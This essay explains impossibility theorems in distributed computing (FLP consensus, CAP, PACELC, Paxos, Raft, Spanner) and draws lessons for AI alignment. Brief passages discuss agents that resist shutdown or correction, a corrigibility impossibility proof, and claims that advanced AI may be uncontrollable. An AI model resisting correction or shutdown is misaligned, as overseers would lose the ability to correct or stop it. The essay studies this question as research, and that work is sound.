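# How impossibility theorems in computing and economics became guides to design, and what that shows for AI alignment

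## What an impossibility theorem is and why its relevance is disputed

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system within a stated model can have every property on a stated list. Physicists call it a no-go theorem. Such proofs are common in mathematics, economics and computer science. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) counted more than a hundred about networks of cooperating computers alone.

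For decades, people have built databases and program checkers and held elections within the limits these theorems set. The CAP theorem limits what a database with copies on several machines can guarantee when its network fails, Rice's theorem limits programs that check other programs, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits voting rules designed to give nobody a reason to vote dishonestly.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers have proved theorems of the same form about artificial agents, but they disagree about what the theorems are useful for. Some treat them as guides to design. Others object that the theorems rule out only things nobody wants, and a few take them as grounds to stop trying to align AI.

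### The parts of a theorem

A small example from Lynch's survey has all the parts of an impossibility theorem. In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard studied two processes (running programs) that share one resource, such as a printer, and coordinate through a single variable in memory. They wanted three properties: the two processes never hold the resource at the same time, the system keeps making progress, and neither process can shut the other out (fairness). They asked how many values the variable needed. Without fairness, two values are enough, one for "busy" and one for "free". Cremers and Hibbard proved that two are too few when fairness is required, and the best design they could find used three.

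Their proof assumes that two values are enough and traces the system through several short histories. With only two values, some pair of these histories must leave the variable with the same value and the first process in the same state, even though the second process is using the resource in one history and is idle in the other. The first process has the same information both times, so it does the same thing. If it goes ahead, it collides with the second process in one history, and if it holds back, it waits needlessly in the other. Lynch found that every one of the hundred proofs rests on this idea that a machine can act only on the information that reaches it.

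Edsger Dijkstra and others had been publishing algorithms for this problem without any formal model, and each paper seemed to Lynch to solve a slightly different problem. An impossibility proof needs a formal model, because a claim about every possible design makes no sense until somebody has said what counts as a design. Cremers and Hibbard therefore had to describe separately what counts as correct behaviour and which implementations they would allow. They also had to replace words like "fair" with a formalization, an exact definition that stands in for an informal goal. Anything the proof relies on is a premise, whether it is a property the system must have or a fact about its surroundings.

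The limit can depend heavily on how a requirement is formalized. Lynch and several colleagues later extended the problem to *n* processes, where fairness can reasonably be defined in two ways. If it means a fixed cap on how often others may overtake a waiting process, the variable needs at least *n* + 1 values. If it means only that no process waits forever, about *n*/2 values are enough. For a hundred processes, the first definition requires at least 101 values, while roughly 50 are enough for the second.

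Impossibility theorems about AI agents have the same structure. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, for instance, proves that no agent can robustly meet both of two conditions that seem desirable in an agent that should be indifferent to its own shutdown.

### Guarantees, worst cases and typical cases

Many impossibility theorems show that no design is guaranteed to succeed. They have the form "for every design *D* there is some circumstance *c* in which *D* fails". This leaves open that some design can succeed, and perhaps nearly always does. It is easy to misread such a theorem as saying that every design fails in every circumstance, which is a much stronger claim and usually false.

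The best-known result in distributed computing shows how different the two can be. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the machines will agree on a value. Michael Ben-Or then let each machine choose at random when the votes it has received do not settle the matter, and with that change the machines agree with probability one. Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, simulated Ben-Or's procedure 100,000 times with five machines, one of which could be faulty. In *Distributed Consensus* (2014), he describes the number of rounds it needs as surprisingly low. According to Brooker, the original theorem means that "exactly this problem is impossible in exactly this system model", though practitioners often take it to mean that agreement between machines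 is impossible.

The proof usually contains no information about how often the bad circumstance comes up. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on Arbital, a wiki with many entries on AI alignment, builds a general argument on this. Roughly speaking, nobody knows a method for predicting how a protein folds that is fast in every case, but biology gets by with proteins that fold reliably. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually halt, but programmers can choose to write programs that halt. The page also gives the second law of thermodynamics as a counterexample to its own title, because that law rules out every perpetual motion machine in this universe, even in ordinary circumstances.

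The distinction is less reassuring for safety work than for biology. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, describes safety as a search for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. A failure that occurs on one in a billion inputs matters little when inputs arrive at random, but it is serious when an attacker is looking for that input.

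### Which limits carry over to real systems

Real systems never match a model exactly, so the usefulness of an impossibility theorem depends on whether the real problem is easier or harder than the one in the model. If no system can solve an easy version of a problem, no system can solve a harder version, because any solution to the harder version would also solve the easy one. A theorist who wants a widely applicable result therefore demands as little of the system as possible and gives it as much help as possible.

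Lynch recommends this and describes doing it with the agreement theorem. After finishing the proof, she and her colleagues noticed that they could require less of the final decision and assume a better message service, with all-or-nothing broadcast instead of individual messages. The impossibility still held with both changes. It therefore covers networks with poorer messaging and the commit problem in databases, where several machines must decide together whether a transaction takes effect.

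An over-strict definition has the opposite effect. Lynch's example is a rule that the system must grant a resource to every process that asks, with no matching rule that a process must return it. One process can then keep the resource forever, so no design can guarantee it to the others. The resulting impossibility theorem is true for what Lynch calls trivial reasons, but it has no bearing on the problem people meant to solve, which does have solutions once the missing rule is added.

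In theorems about idealized agents, it can be hard to tell whether a premise helps the agent or places a requirement on it. Unlimited computing power helps the agent, so a limit that holds despite it also holds for weaker machines. Perfectly consistent preferences can be a further requirement in a proof, though they may look like help, and the result then does not apply to agents whose preferences are less consistent.

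### The strawman charge

The strawman charge is the objection that a theorem rules out only a formalization nobody needs or would build. It can apply even if the proof is correct. An informal goal such as "safe" or "under control" can be formalized in many ways, and theorists tend to pick definitions that are clean enough to reason about. Clean definitions often require that a property always hold, for every input, with no error, and these absolute requirements are the most likely to be unachievable. We should therefore expect a steady supply of impossibility theorems even if every version of the goal that anybody needs were achievable, so the theorems are weak evidence that the goal itself is unachievable.

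*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) recounts a notorious example from physics. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables, meaning no deeper unobserved facts, could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions was equivalent to the conclusion. Three decades later other physicists, unaware of Hermann's objection, were still citing the proof as decisive. John Bell eventually called it "not merely false but foolish". But the philosopher Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim.

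Brcic and Yampolskiy, who collect impossibility theorems for AI, give the charge some support. They report that certain results are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Their table of theorems lists Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, raised this kind of objection to work on corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down and do not try to influence that decision. Researchers had tried for years to write down preferences that would produce such an agent, without full success. Byrnes attributed the difficulty to the premise that the agent's preferences concern only future states of the world. People also care about what happens along the way, and Byrnes concluded that it is "folly for us to build AIs that purely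 have preferences over future states". Byrnes proposed an agent that also scores each plan on whether humans remain in control as it is carried out.

Someone who brings the strawman charge also has to get the premises right. A commenter looked up the original papers and found that they defined the agent's reward or utility over whole histories. The commenter suggested that the premise was "a simplification used in thought experiments, not an actual constraint". Byrnes admitted he had not read one of the papers, but he still thought that leading researchers pictured powerful AI the way he had described.

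### The reply, and a rival lesson

Defenders of impossibility theorems can grant that nobody wants the thing the theorem rules out. They reply that the proof identifies a set of premises that cannot all hold together, so every system that works must break at least one of them. A designer can weaken each premise in turn and see what becomes achievable. A weakened premise is called a relaxation, and the resulting list of designs, with what each gives up, is called a menu. On this view, a critic who objects that nobody would insist on some premise has already chosen which premise to weaken. nLab's *no-go theorem*, an entry in a reference wiki for mathematics and physics, makes the same point that such theorems often bring out loopholes because they depend on assumptions. Dardashti goes further and argues that physicists can respond to a no-go theorem by giving up the goal, a physical assumption,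 the theoretical framework or the mathematics that represents it.

An impossibility theorem's listed premises may not include every assumption that could be relaxed, and Dardashti's main case is a warning about that. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only trivially, with neither affecting the other. Much of the research on combining them stopped. Between 1971 and 1974 three groups combined them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry, by using a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had used to represent symmetries. The choice of algebra was the most valuable assumption to relax, but it is not among the theorem's five numbered conditions, and the theorem had led people away from it. None of the three groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their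 original papers did not mention it.

Alignment researchers cite the CAP theorem as a model for using impossibility results constructively. Several recent papers on language models propose a similar conflict between three desirable properties and recommend that developers choose openly which to weaken. But the theorem also appears in arguments that researchers should find out whether a problem is solvable before working on it for years. Remmelt (2023), in *The Control Problem*, lists combining the three CAP properties alongside perpetual motion among the problems that researchers pursued until someone proved them impossible, and asks whether long-term control of advanced AI belongs there too. Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable, and that computer scientists usually rule out that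 a problem is unsolvable before they commit to it.

Lynch allows for both lessons. The most obvious use of an impossibility result is to show people when to stop, but Lynch predicts that most developers who meet one will keep going, because they have "some flexibility in their goals" and can settle for a system that works with high enough probability. Whether a theorem is a reason to stop or a list of options depends on that flexibility. Remmelt lists the CAP theorem alongside perpetual motion, which is an awkward pairing because replicated databases have many useful approximations and perpetual motion has none. Remmelt could answer that a mistake leading to human extinction leaves no room to settle for less, and if that is right, the comparison with databases fails. However, Remmelt's essay contains no formal proof that control is impossible, and intuition is a poor substitute because even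 Lynch's hunches about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time.

### From a theorem to a design

As a working method, the constructive reply comes to five steps. A theorem about message delivery from Lynch's survey runs through all of them.

1. Write out the premises, including those that seem too obvious to mention. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets if it has only a limited stock of packet labels and if, in the best case, a bounded number of packets is enough for each message. Network engineers found the result natural, almost folk wisdom. Lynch doubted that any of them would have thought to state the last condition.

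2. Check each premise against the system to be built. A protocol that numbers its packets without limit has no fixed stock of labels, and this theorem does not apply to it.

3. Relax the premises one at a time. Attiya, Fischer, Wang and Zuck dropped the best-case bound, which had looked like a technicality, and found a protocol that works with finitely many labels. Lynch and colleagues were trying to prove at the time that no such protocol could exist.

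4. Measure the price of each relaxation. The new protocol needs more and more packets for each later message, even when nothing goes wrong, so the network gets slower for as long as it runs. Lynch judged it impractical.

5. Declare what the design gives up. Lynch hoped that an impossibility result would at least make developers clarify what their systems accomplish. Nearly 25 years later Brooker called that "something of a hopeful dream".

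## Deciding what a replicated database does when its network fails

A replicated database keeps copies of the same data on several machines, called replicas, so that the data survives if one machine breaks and users in distant places can each reach a nearby copy. The replicas keep each other up to date by exchanging messages. A network failure that stops some replicas from communicating with others is called a partition. Replicas on both sides of a partition are still running and receiving requests from users, so the designer has to decide in advance how they will respond.

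In 2000 Eric Brewer of the University of California, Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch defined the three terms exactly and proved the conjecture in their 2002 paper, *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Engineers now call the result the CAP theorem, after the initials.

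### The theorem and its proof

Consistency in this theorem means linearizability, the guarantee that the replicas together behave like one up-to-date copy. Every read and write must look as though it happened at a single instant, in one common order. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value or a later one. If a customer deposits money at one branch and then phones a relative, who checks the balance at another, the relative must see the deposit.

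Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. The definition sets no time limit, but a system that leaves even one request in a million unanswered does not meet it. Error messages do not count as responses because, as The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* points out, a system could otherwise be available by returning an error every time.

Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

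The theorem concerns a simple database with a single stored value that users can read or overwrite. No such database can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may lose messages. Most real databases offer these same operations and much more, so the limit applies to them too.

*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, a 2012 review by Gilbert and Lynch, gives a proof that compares two histories. In both, a partition separates server 1 from all the other servers. A client asks server 1 to store the value *v*₁ in one history and *v*₂ in the other. Availability requires server 1 to confirm the write without waiting for servers it cannot reach. Another client then asks server 2 for the value. Server 2 has received the same messages in both histories, so it does the same thing in both. Any value it returns is wrong in at least one history. If it waits for more information, none arrives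 and the client never gets an answer.

Gilbert and Lynch proved that the same result holds even when the machines have clocks that run at the same rate and the network either delivers each message within a known time or loses it. A machine can then use its clock to detect that a message is missing, but not to recover what the message contained.

Clocks do help with a more modest goal, which is to answer every request and to be consistent whenever the network loses no messages. Without clocks, even this is impossible, because a server must eventually answer, and a message that would have changed its answer may still be on its way. If that message then arrives, the network has lost nothing, but the answer was still wrong. With clocks and a known limit on delivery time, a server can request the current value from a central machine, wait long enough for a message to travel there and back, and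 use its own older copy only if no reply comes.

### Why "pick two of three" is misleading

Network partitions can happen whether or not a database is designed for them, so a designer cannot guarantee both consistency and availability by giving up partition tolerance. If the designer assumes that partitions never happen and one does, whatever the database does will break one of the two guarantees. People often summarize the theorem as "pick two of three", which implies that this choice is possible, and Gilbert and Lynch's first paper also describes any two of the properties as achievable.

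A designer can make partitions rarer, for example by putting all the replicas in one building. Brewer later suggested that choosing consistency and availability should mean making partitions much less likely than other disasters, such as several machines failing at once.

This theorem, like many others, rules out only a guarantee, but the slogan also makes the loss sound permanent. A database can be both consistent and available while its network is working and messages arrive on time, and during a partition it can favor consistency for some requests and availability for others. A more accurate summary is that a database whose network may partition cannot always be both consistent and available.

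### The options during a partition

One option is to refuse requests on the minority side. Suppose a database has five replicas and counts a write as complete once three of them have stored it. If a partition leaves three replicas on one side and two on the other, the three can carry on and the two must stop. Any two majorities share at least one replica, so the two sides can never both complete writes. Every later majority also includes a replica that stored the latest write. Google's Chubby, a service that other Google systems use to coordinate, works this way. Gilbert and Lynch think the choice suits Chubby because each installation normally runs in a single data centre, where partitions are rare.

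Users who can reach only the minority side get no service, so the database is not available in the theorem's sense. If the network splits evenly, neither side has a majority and no users get service. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about distributed computing, proves that this weakness is unavoidable, because no protocol can stay both correct and responsive if half or more of its replicas may fail.

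Another option is to keep answering requests on every side of the failure. Each side logs the writes it accepts, and the database merges the logs once the network recovers. To find conflicts, each copy can carry a count of the updates it includes from each machine. If one copy has the counts (3, 1) and the other has (2, 2), each includes an update that the other lacks, so users changed them independently.

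Some data is easy to merge. Amazon merged two versions of a shopping cart by keeping every item that appeared in either, so deleted items could come back. Keeping separate sets of added and deleted items avoids this. Deposits are also easy, because the total is the same in any order. Withdrawals that depend on a sufficient balance are harder, because one withdrawal may use up the money needed for the next.

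The designer can choose among weaker forms of consistency, which determine what users may see before the replicas are reconciled. Eventual consistency guarantees only that the replicas will agree at some point after updates stop and messages get through. A user could store 10, then store 5, and still read 10. Causal consistency also ensures that nobody sees an update before the updates it depends on, so a reply never appears before the question it answers. Unrelated updates may still appear in different orders to different people. Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin proved in 2011 that, in general, a database that stays available cannot guarantee anything stronger than causal consistency.

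Neither promise includes a deadline. Gilbert and Lynch define one that does, called Delayed-*t* consistency. Once the network has gone longer than *t* without losing a message, every later read must take account of all writes made before that interval. A central machine numbers the writes and keeps resending them until every replica has confirmed them. This method needs clocks, for the reason given above.

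The acceptable amount of staleness can also vary with circumstances. Haifeng Yu and Amin Vahdat built a toolkit that lets an application adjust this limit as it runs. An airline can sell seats using slightly old data while the plane is mostly empty, then require more accurate data as it fills. Such a system guarantees neither of the theorem's properties, since its data may be out of date and it may still have to stop during a long partition. But it can keep working through more network trouble than a fully consistent system could.

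The last option is to treat different data or operations differently. An online shop can tolerate occasional errors in its carts but not in its billing records. It can show old stock figures while a customer browses and require current ones at checkout. A classified-ads site could keep Californian ads on the west coast and New York ads on the east coast, so that a network failure between the coasts affects only people looking at ads from the other coast.

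These divisions need care because the parts interact. Gilbert and Lynch consider a database in which every read gets an answer and every write is fully consistent. A write can then finish only after it reaches every server that might answer a read, so one crashed server blocks all writes.

### Brewer's procedure

Brewer later turned these options into a procedure for handling partitions, with three stages: detect the partition, enter a restricted mode, and recover.

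In practice, a machine detects a partition when a reply fails to arrive in time. The program can then cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead with it, which risks inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the choice. The two sides may detect the partition at different times, and sometimes only one side detects it. A short time limit gives users faster responses, but it also triggers the restricted mode when the network is merely slow.

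What the restricted mode allows depends on the database's invariants, the rules that its data should always satisfy. The designer lists every operation against every invariant and works out whether the operation could break it. If it could, the designer can forbid the operation, delay it, modify it, or allow it and plan a repair. For a bank, part of the table might look like this:

| Operation | Balance never falls below zero | No two accounts share a number |
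| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit cash | Safe: allow | Safe: allow |
| Withdraw cash | At risk: refuse, cap, or allow and repair | Safe: allow |
| Transfer to another bank | At risk: record the order, send it after recovery | Safe: allow |
| Open an account | Safe: allow | At risk: allow, renumber duplicates after recovery |

The table is harder to write than it looks, because the designer has to know every invariant. A consistent database can preserve rules that nobody has written down, since each operation runs as if on a single machine with current data. Once both sides accept changes independently, those changes can break a forgotten rule without anyone noticing.

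Recovery begins when messages get through again. The database first brings the replicas to a common state, for instance by going back to the last state they shared and replaying both logs in an agreed order. It must then compensate for mistakes that have already affected people outside the system. If a shop has processed the same order twice, it can cancel one copy, refund the customer and apologize. Brewer accepts that a refund is not the same as never having charged the customer. Without the log, the shop could not tell an accidental duplicate from a deliberate second order.

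### One account, two withdrawals

Suppose a bank keeps an account with a balance of 100 on two replicas, East and West, and a network partition stops the replicas from communicating. The account's two holders then each try to withdraw 80, one at East and one at West.

The bank could refuse withdrawals on one side. If East is the primary replica, it pays 80 and records a balance of 20, while West turns its customer away. The records stay correct, but West would have refused even if the whole 100 were still there, because it can't check with East. If East crashed, nobody could withdraw anything. Majority voting doesn't help with only two replicas, since each has one vote out of two and both would refuse. With a third replica, whichever side can reach it has a majority and can pay.

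The bank could instead pay both customers and repair the account afterwards. Each replica then records a balance of 20. If the database reconciles them by keeping the most recent balance, the account shows 20 and one payment of 80 has disappeared from the books. If it combines the two withdrawals, it gets the true figure:

100 − 80 − 80 = −60

Software cannot recover the cash, so the bank has to ask the customers for 60 and may charge a fee. This design is reasonable for a bank, which knows its customers and can pursue them for a debt of limited size, but it would be a poor one if nobody could compensate for the mistake.

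The third option is to cap each side's total withdrawals at 50 while the partition lasts. The two sides can then pay out at most 100, so the balance cannot fall below zero. But neither customer gets the 80 they asked for, although the account could have covered one of them. If they had asked for 40 each, both would have got their money, whereas under the primary-replica design, only one would have. The caps can be any two amounts that add up to no more than the shared balance, and a deposit of 30 at West could safely raise West's cap from 50 to 80.

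Capping leaves the database inconsistent, because West still shows a balance of 100 after East has paid out 50. It also gives up some availability, since West may refuse a withdrawal that a single up-to-date copy would allow. But the bank keeps the rule it cares about most, and both sides can still serve small withdrawals.

When a cash machine loses contact with the bank, it allows withdrawals up to a fixed limit, such as $200, whatever the account balance. This limits the bank's possible loss but doesn't rule it out. Banks accept the risk because a working cash machine earns them money.

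### A second menu: getting machines to agree

The three-replica design relies on the majority agreeing about which withdrawals happened and in what order. Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Each machine starts with a proposed value, and a protocol must meet three conditions. No two machines may decide on different values (agreement), the decision must be a value that some machine proposed (validity), and every working machine must eventually decide (termination).

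In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved the agreement theorem from the previous section: no protocol can guarantee all three properties. Its premises seem fairly mild. The network delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The machines have no synchronized clocks and are deterministic, so their behaviour depends only on their starting state and the messages they receive. At most one machine may crash, and the others cannot detect whether it has crashed or is only slow.

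The proof constructs a run in which the machines never decide. Suppose the machines must choose 0 or 1, and call the system undecided if either outcome is still possible, depending on how messages arrive and whether a machine fails. The argument has three steps.

1. The system can start out undecided. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. Some sets of starting values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Moving from one kind to the other by changing one machine's value at a time, there must be a point where a single change flips the outcome. But that machine might crash before sending anything. The others would then receive the same messages with either value and make the same decision, so the change could not have flipped the outcome.

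2. An undecided system can deliver any waiting message and still be undecided, if it delivers suitable other messages first. Suppose this were false for some message to a machine *p*. There would then be two states, one delivery apart, such that delivering the message in one settles the outcome as 0 and in the other as 1. If the delivery that separates the states goes to a different machine, the two deliveries have the same effect in either order, so a system already settled on 0 could still reach 1. If it goes to *p*, imagine that *p* falls silent. The other machines have to decide without it, since it may have crashed. Yet *p*'s delayed messages could arrive afterwards and lead to either outcome. Both cases are contradictions.

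3. Repeating the second step for each machine in turn, and always delivering its oldest waiting message, gives an endless run. Every message arrives, and the system never decides.

The protocol fails in this run because it has to allow for a crash, even though no machine actually crashes. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) adds that the chance of getting stuck in such a run can be arbitrarily small.

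The consensus theorem and the CAP theorem make different assumptions. The CAP theorem assumes that the network can lose messages, and it requires correct answers even from a machine that is cut off. The consensus theorem assumes that messages eventually arrive, and it treats a cut-off machine as crashed, so that machine doesn't have to answer. The Paper Trail's *FLP and CAP aren't the same thing* shows that solving the consensus problem, even if it were possible, would not get around the CAP theorem, because a cut-off machine still could not learn what the others had decided. The consensus theorem is more surprising because it proves a task impossible even when much less can go wrong.

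Fischer and his colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice", and suggested more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements. Researchers have since relaxed several of the proof's premises.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, replaced the assumption that messages can always take arbitrarily long. In one version of its model, delays have a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In another, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards. The paper's protocols never produce disagreement, however unreliable the network is, and they reach a decision once the network has worked well for long enough. They need more than half of the machines to keep working, whereas a protocol that has reliable timing throughout can survive any number of crashes. DISC (2007), the distributed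 computing conference, announced a major prize for the paper and said it "gave practitioners the right tool" for building systems that survive faults.

In this model, a protocol may need the good period to make progress, but it doesn't need it to stay safe. A correct protocol must work no matter when the good period begins. Suppose bad timing could make two machines running such a protocol disagree. The disagreement would happen at some definite moment, and the good period might begin just after it. The protocol would then have failed in a case where it is supposed to work. So a correct protocol never produces disagreement, even if the good period never comes.

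Ben-Or's randomized method, from the previous section, relaxes the premise that machines behave deterministically. In each round, a machine broadcasts its current value and waits for messages from all but *t* of the machines, where *t* is the number that may be faulty. If it receives the same value from more than half of all the machines, it broadcasts that value with a mark. It then collects a second set of messages. If more than *t* of them are marked, it decides on their value. If at least one but no more than *t* are marked, it adopts their value for the next round, and if none are, it picks 0 or 1 at random. The drawback is that nobody can say in advance how many rounds a decision will take.

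Because machines have no way to detect a crash, Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, gave each one a failure detector, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. The detector may keep adding working machines to its list and removing them forever. The machines can still reach consensus if more than half of them keep working and two conditions eventually hold: each crashed machine is permanently suspected by some working machine, and at least one working machine is not suspected by any of the others. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, the machines may fail to decide, but they will never decide on different values.

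Failure detectors also depend on timing, although their definition does not mention it. Most use timeouts. A machine suspects that another has crashed after a long silence, and if it is wrong, it waits longer the next time. Chandra and Toueg acknowledge that no program can implement an adequate detector on a network with no timing guarantees, because that would contradict the original theorem. Detectors help because they let designers prove a protocol correct without choosing exact time limits.

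In *More Choices Allow More Faults*, Chaudhuri (1992) relaxed the requirement that all machines agree on a single value, allowing them to settle on up to *k* different values. This problem, called *k*-set agreement, can be solved if at most *k* − 1 machines crash. In the solution, *k* chosen machines send out their values, and every machine adopts the first value it receives. At least one of the *k* survives, so every working machine receives a value, and the machines adopt at most *k* different values. Other researchers later proved that the problem can't be solved if *k* machines may crash. A system that tolerates two crashes must therefore accept up to three different decisions, which is little use to a bank that needs one list of transactions.

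Fischer and his colleagues also considered the case where machines can crash only before the protocol starts. If more than half of the machines are working at the start, a deterministic protocol can reach agreement even with unlimited delays and no list of which machines have crashed. Real machines do crash while working, so this result is mainly useful for showing that the difficulty comes from crashes at unpredictable moments.

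### What practical protocols use

Most practical consensus protocols rely on partial synchrony. According to Gilbert and Lynch, most are designed for networks that eventually behave well, and most elect a leader, which plays the same role as a failure detector. The Harvard course notes *Failure detectors* describe the original protocols of Ben-Or and of Chandra and Toueg as impractical because they send so many messages, but point out that protocols in everyday use share many of their features.

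Paxos, the best-known practical protocol, is an example. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes a version in which a machine proposing a value first chooses a number and sends it to a majority of the machines. Each of them promises to ignore lower-numbered proposals and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. The proposer must then propose the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported to it, and may choose its own value only if none was reported. A value becomes final once a majority has accepted the same proposal. Because any two majorities share at least one machine, no later proposer can miss a final value and replace it with a different one.

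Paxos can still run forever without deciding. One machine collects promises for proposal 1, but before the others accept it, a second machine collects their promises for proposal 2, so they ignore proposal 1. The first machine tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. This is an example of the endless run in the proof. The remedy is to elect one leader and let only that machine make proposals. Lamport notes that the theorem applies to this election too, so a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If the election goes wrong and two machines act as leader, the protocol may stall, but it will not choose two values.

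*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a newer protocol designed to be easier to understand. Raft uses both timeouts and randomness. Each server waits a random length of time without receiving a message from the leader before it starts an election, so two candidates rarely start together and split the vote. Extreme delays or faulty clocks can stop a Raft system from responding, but they cannot make its records disagree. A typical group has five servers and can keep working after losing two.

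Lamport illustrates the use of such a protocol with a bank. The replicas run Paxos once for each entry in a numbered list of commands, and every replica carries out the commands in order. A withdrawal command reduces the balance only if there is enough money. If the bank in the earlier example adds a third replica on East's side of the partition, East can get its withdrawal of 80 accepted as, say, command 57. West cannot reach a majority, so its customer has to wait. If the request is still pending when the network recovers, it becomes command 58. By then the balance is 20, so all three replicas reject the withdrawal.

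## What the database choice costs, and whether the CAP theorem helped

The CAP theorem limits a database only while its network is failing, but the design of the bank's database in the previous section can slow withdrawals every day. If East must hear from a second replica before it approves a withdrawal, each customer waits for a message to travel there and back, even when every machine and cable is working.

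### The cost of waiting for other replicas

In 2012 the database researcher Daniel Abadi proposed adding to the CAP theorem's choice the tradeoff that designers face when the network is working normally. He called the result PACELC. If there is a partition (P), the designer chooses between availability (A) and consistency (C). Else (E), the designer trades latency (L), the time users wait for a response, against consistency (C).

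The second choice arises from replication itself. A database that has to survive the loss of a building needs a copy somewhere else. When a user changes a value, the database can wait until the other copy has the change before confirming it, which is slow, or it can confirm the change immediately, and someone reading the other copy may get the old value. It could also send every read to one main copy so that nobody gets an old value, but users far from that copy would wait longer for every answer.

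Abadi sorted the databases of the time by their default behaviour:

| | Prefers speed when the network works | Prefers consistency when the network works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers availability in a partition | Amazon's Dynamo, Facebook's Cassandra | MongoDB |
| Prefers consistency in a partition | Yahoo's PNUTS | Google's Megastore |

In normal operation, PNUTS answers reads from any copy of an item, including one that is out of date. If a partition cuts off the main copy, PNUTS refuses changes to that item. The refusal keeps the data from becoming less consistent than it already was, but it makes PNUTS seem, strangely, to become more consistent when the network fails.

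Theorists have proved that some of the delay is unavoidable. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, collected their results. Let *d* be the time a message takes to get from one replica to another. If the database is linearizable, the strict consistency of the CAP theorem, reads and writes both take time that grows in proportion to *d*. A slightly weaker guarantee, sequential consistency, puts all operations in one order that respects each user's own sequence of actions but need not match real time. For that guarantee, the time *r* for a read and the time *w* for a write must satisfy

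*r* + *w* ≥ *d*

A designer can therefore make reads immediate if writes wait, or make writes immediate if reads wait. With causal consistency, neither has to wait for the network. Kleppmann treats a partition as a very large *d*, so a strictly consistent operation may take as long as the partition lasts. The bounds cover both halves of PACELC and also show how waiting times grow as the network gets slower.

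Distance sets a minimum for *d*. Light travels about a foot per nanosecond, so a message to a replica 1,000 miles away and back needs at least 10 milliseconds, and longer through real cables. Tests that Abadi cites are consistent with this. In Cassandra, checking several replicas before each read could take four or more times as long as checking one. In another Amazon database, consistent reads took almost no extra time, but that test ran within a single region. Abadi also cites evidence that an extra 100 milliseconds of delay can sharply reduce the chance that a customer stays or comes back.

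### Spanner and the cost of a reliable network

Google's Spanner, a database with replicas around the world, always preserves consistency. It replicates each group of data with Paxos, so the minority side of a partition stops, and Spanner is not available in the theorem's sense. In 2017 Brewer, by then at Google, nevertheless described it as "effectively CA", meaning that its users can treat it as both consistent and available.

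Brewer set two conditions for using that label. Outages must be so rare that users ignore them, and partitions must cause only a small share of those outages. Inside Google, Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Brewer counts users as ignoring outages if they don't write code to handle them. He reported that Spanner's many users inside Google assume it will be available.

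For the second condition, Brewer gave a breakdown of incidents:

| Cause | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Users, for example by overloading or misconfiguring the database | 52.5% |
| Software bugs | 13.3% |
| Servers, power and other infrastructure apart from the network | 12.1% |
| Other | 10.9% |
| Network | 7.6% |
| Google's own operators | 3.7% |

These percentages count incidents without weighting them by harm, and many of the incidents never became outages. The two largest outages came from software bugs that hit every replica of a database at once. Network failures had caused no large outage, although they did cut off individual data centres and regions. Users cut off along with a replica often had no working connection themselves, so they could not have noticed that Spanner was down.

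Brewer attributes Spanner's availability mainly to Google's network. He says its unusually accurate synchronized clocks contribute little, though many people assume they are how Spanner gets around the theorem. Google owns the cables and routers that carry Spanner's messages, and each data centre typically has at least three independent fibre connections. The main remaining danger is a bad update that breaks several routes at once, so engineers try to limit how much of the network any one update can affect. Spanner relaxes a premise about its surroundings by making partitions rare, but this requires a private global network, which few organizations can afford. Brewer had not worked on Spanner but acknowledged a bias as a Google employee.

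Chubby, the Google coordination service from the previous section, shows how much this investment can achieve. Early on, it had nine outages of at least 30 seconds in 700 days, and six of them involved the network. By 2017 its widely distributed installations were available 99.99958% of the time, or all but a little over two minutes a year. That is still not a guarantee, which users can easily forget. In 2009 Google's engineers had started switching Chubby off on purpose to keep learning which other services depended on it.

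Other networks fail more often. In *The Network is Reliable*, Bailis and Kingsbury collected reports of real failures, though they warn that many are anecdotal. A study of five years of records from a Californian network with more than 200 routers found over 500 partitions that isolated some machines. Those caused by hardware lasted more than eight hours on average. In another case, a partition cut off the main replica of a MongoDB database on Amazon's cloud, and one of the remaining replicas took over. When the old main replica came back two hours later, it undid everything written in the meantime.

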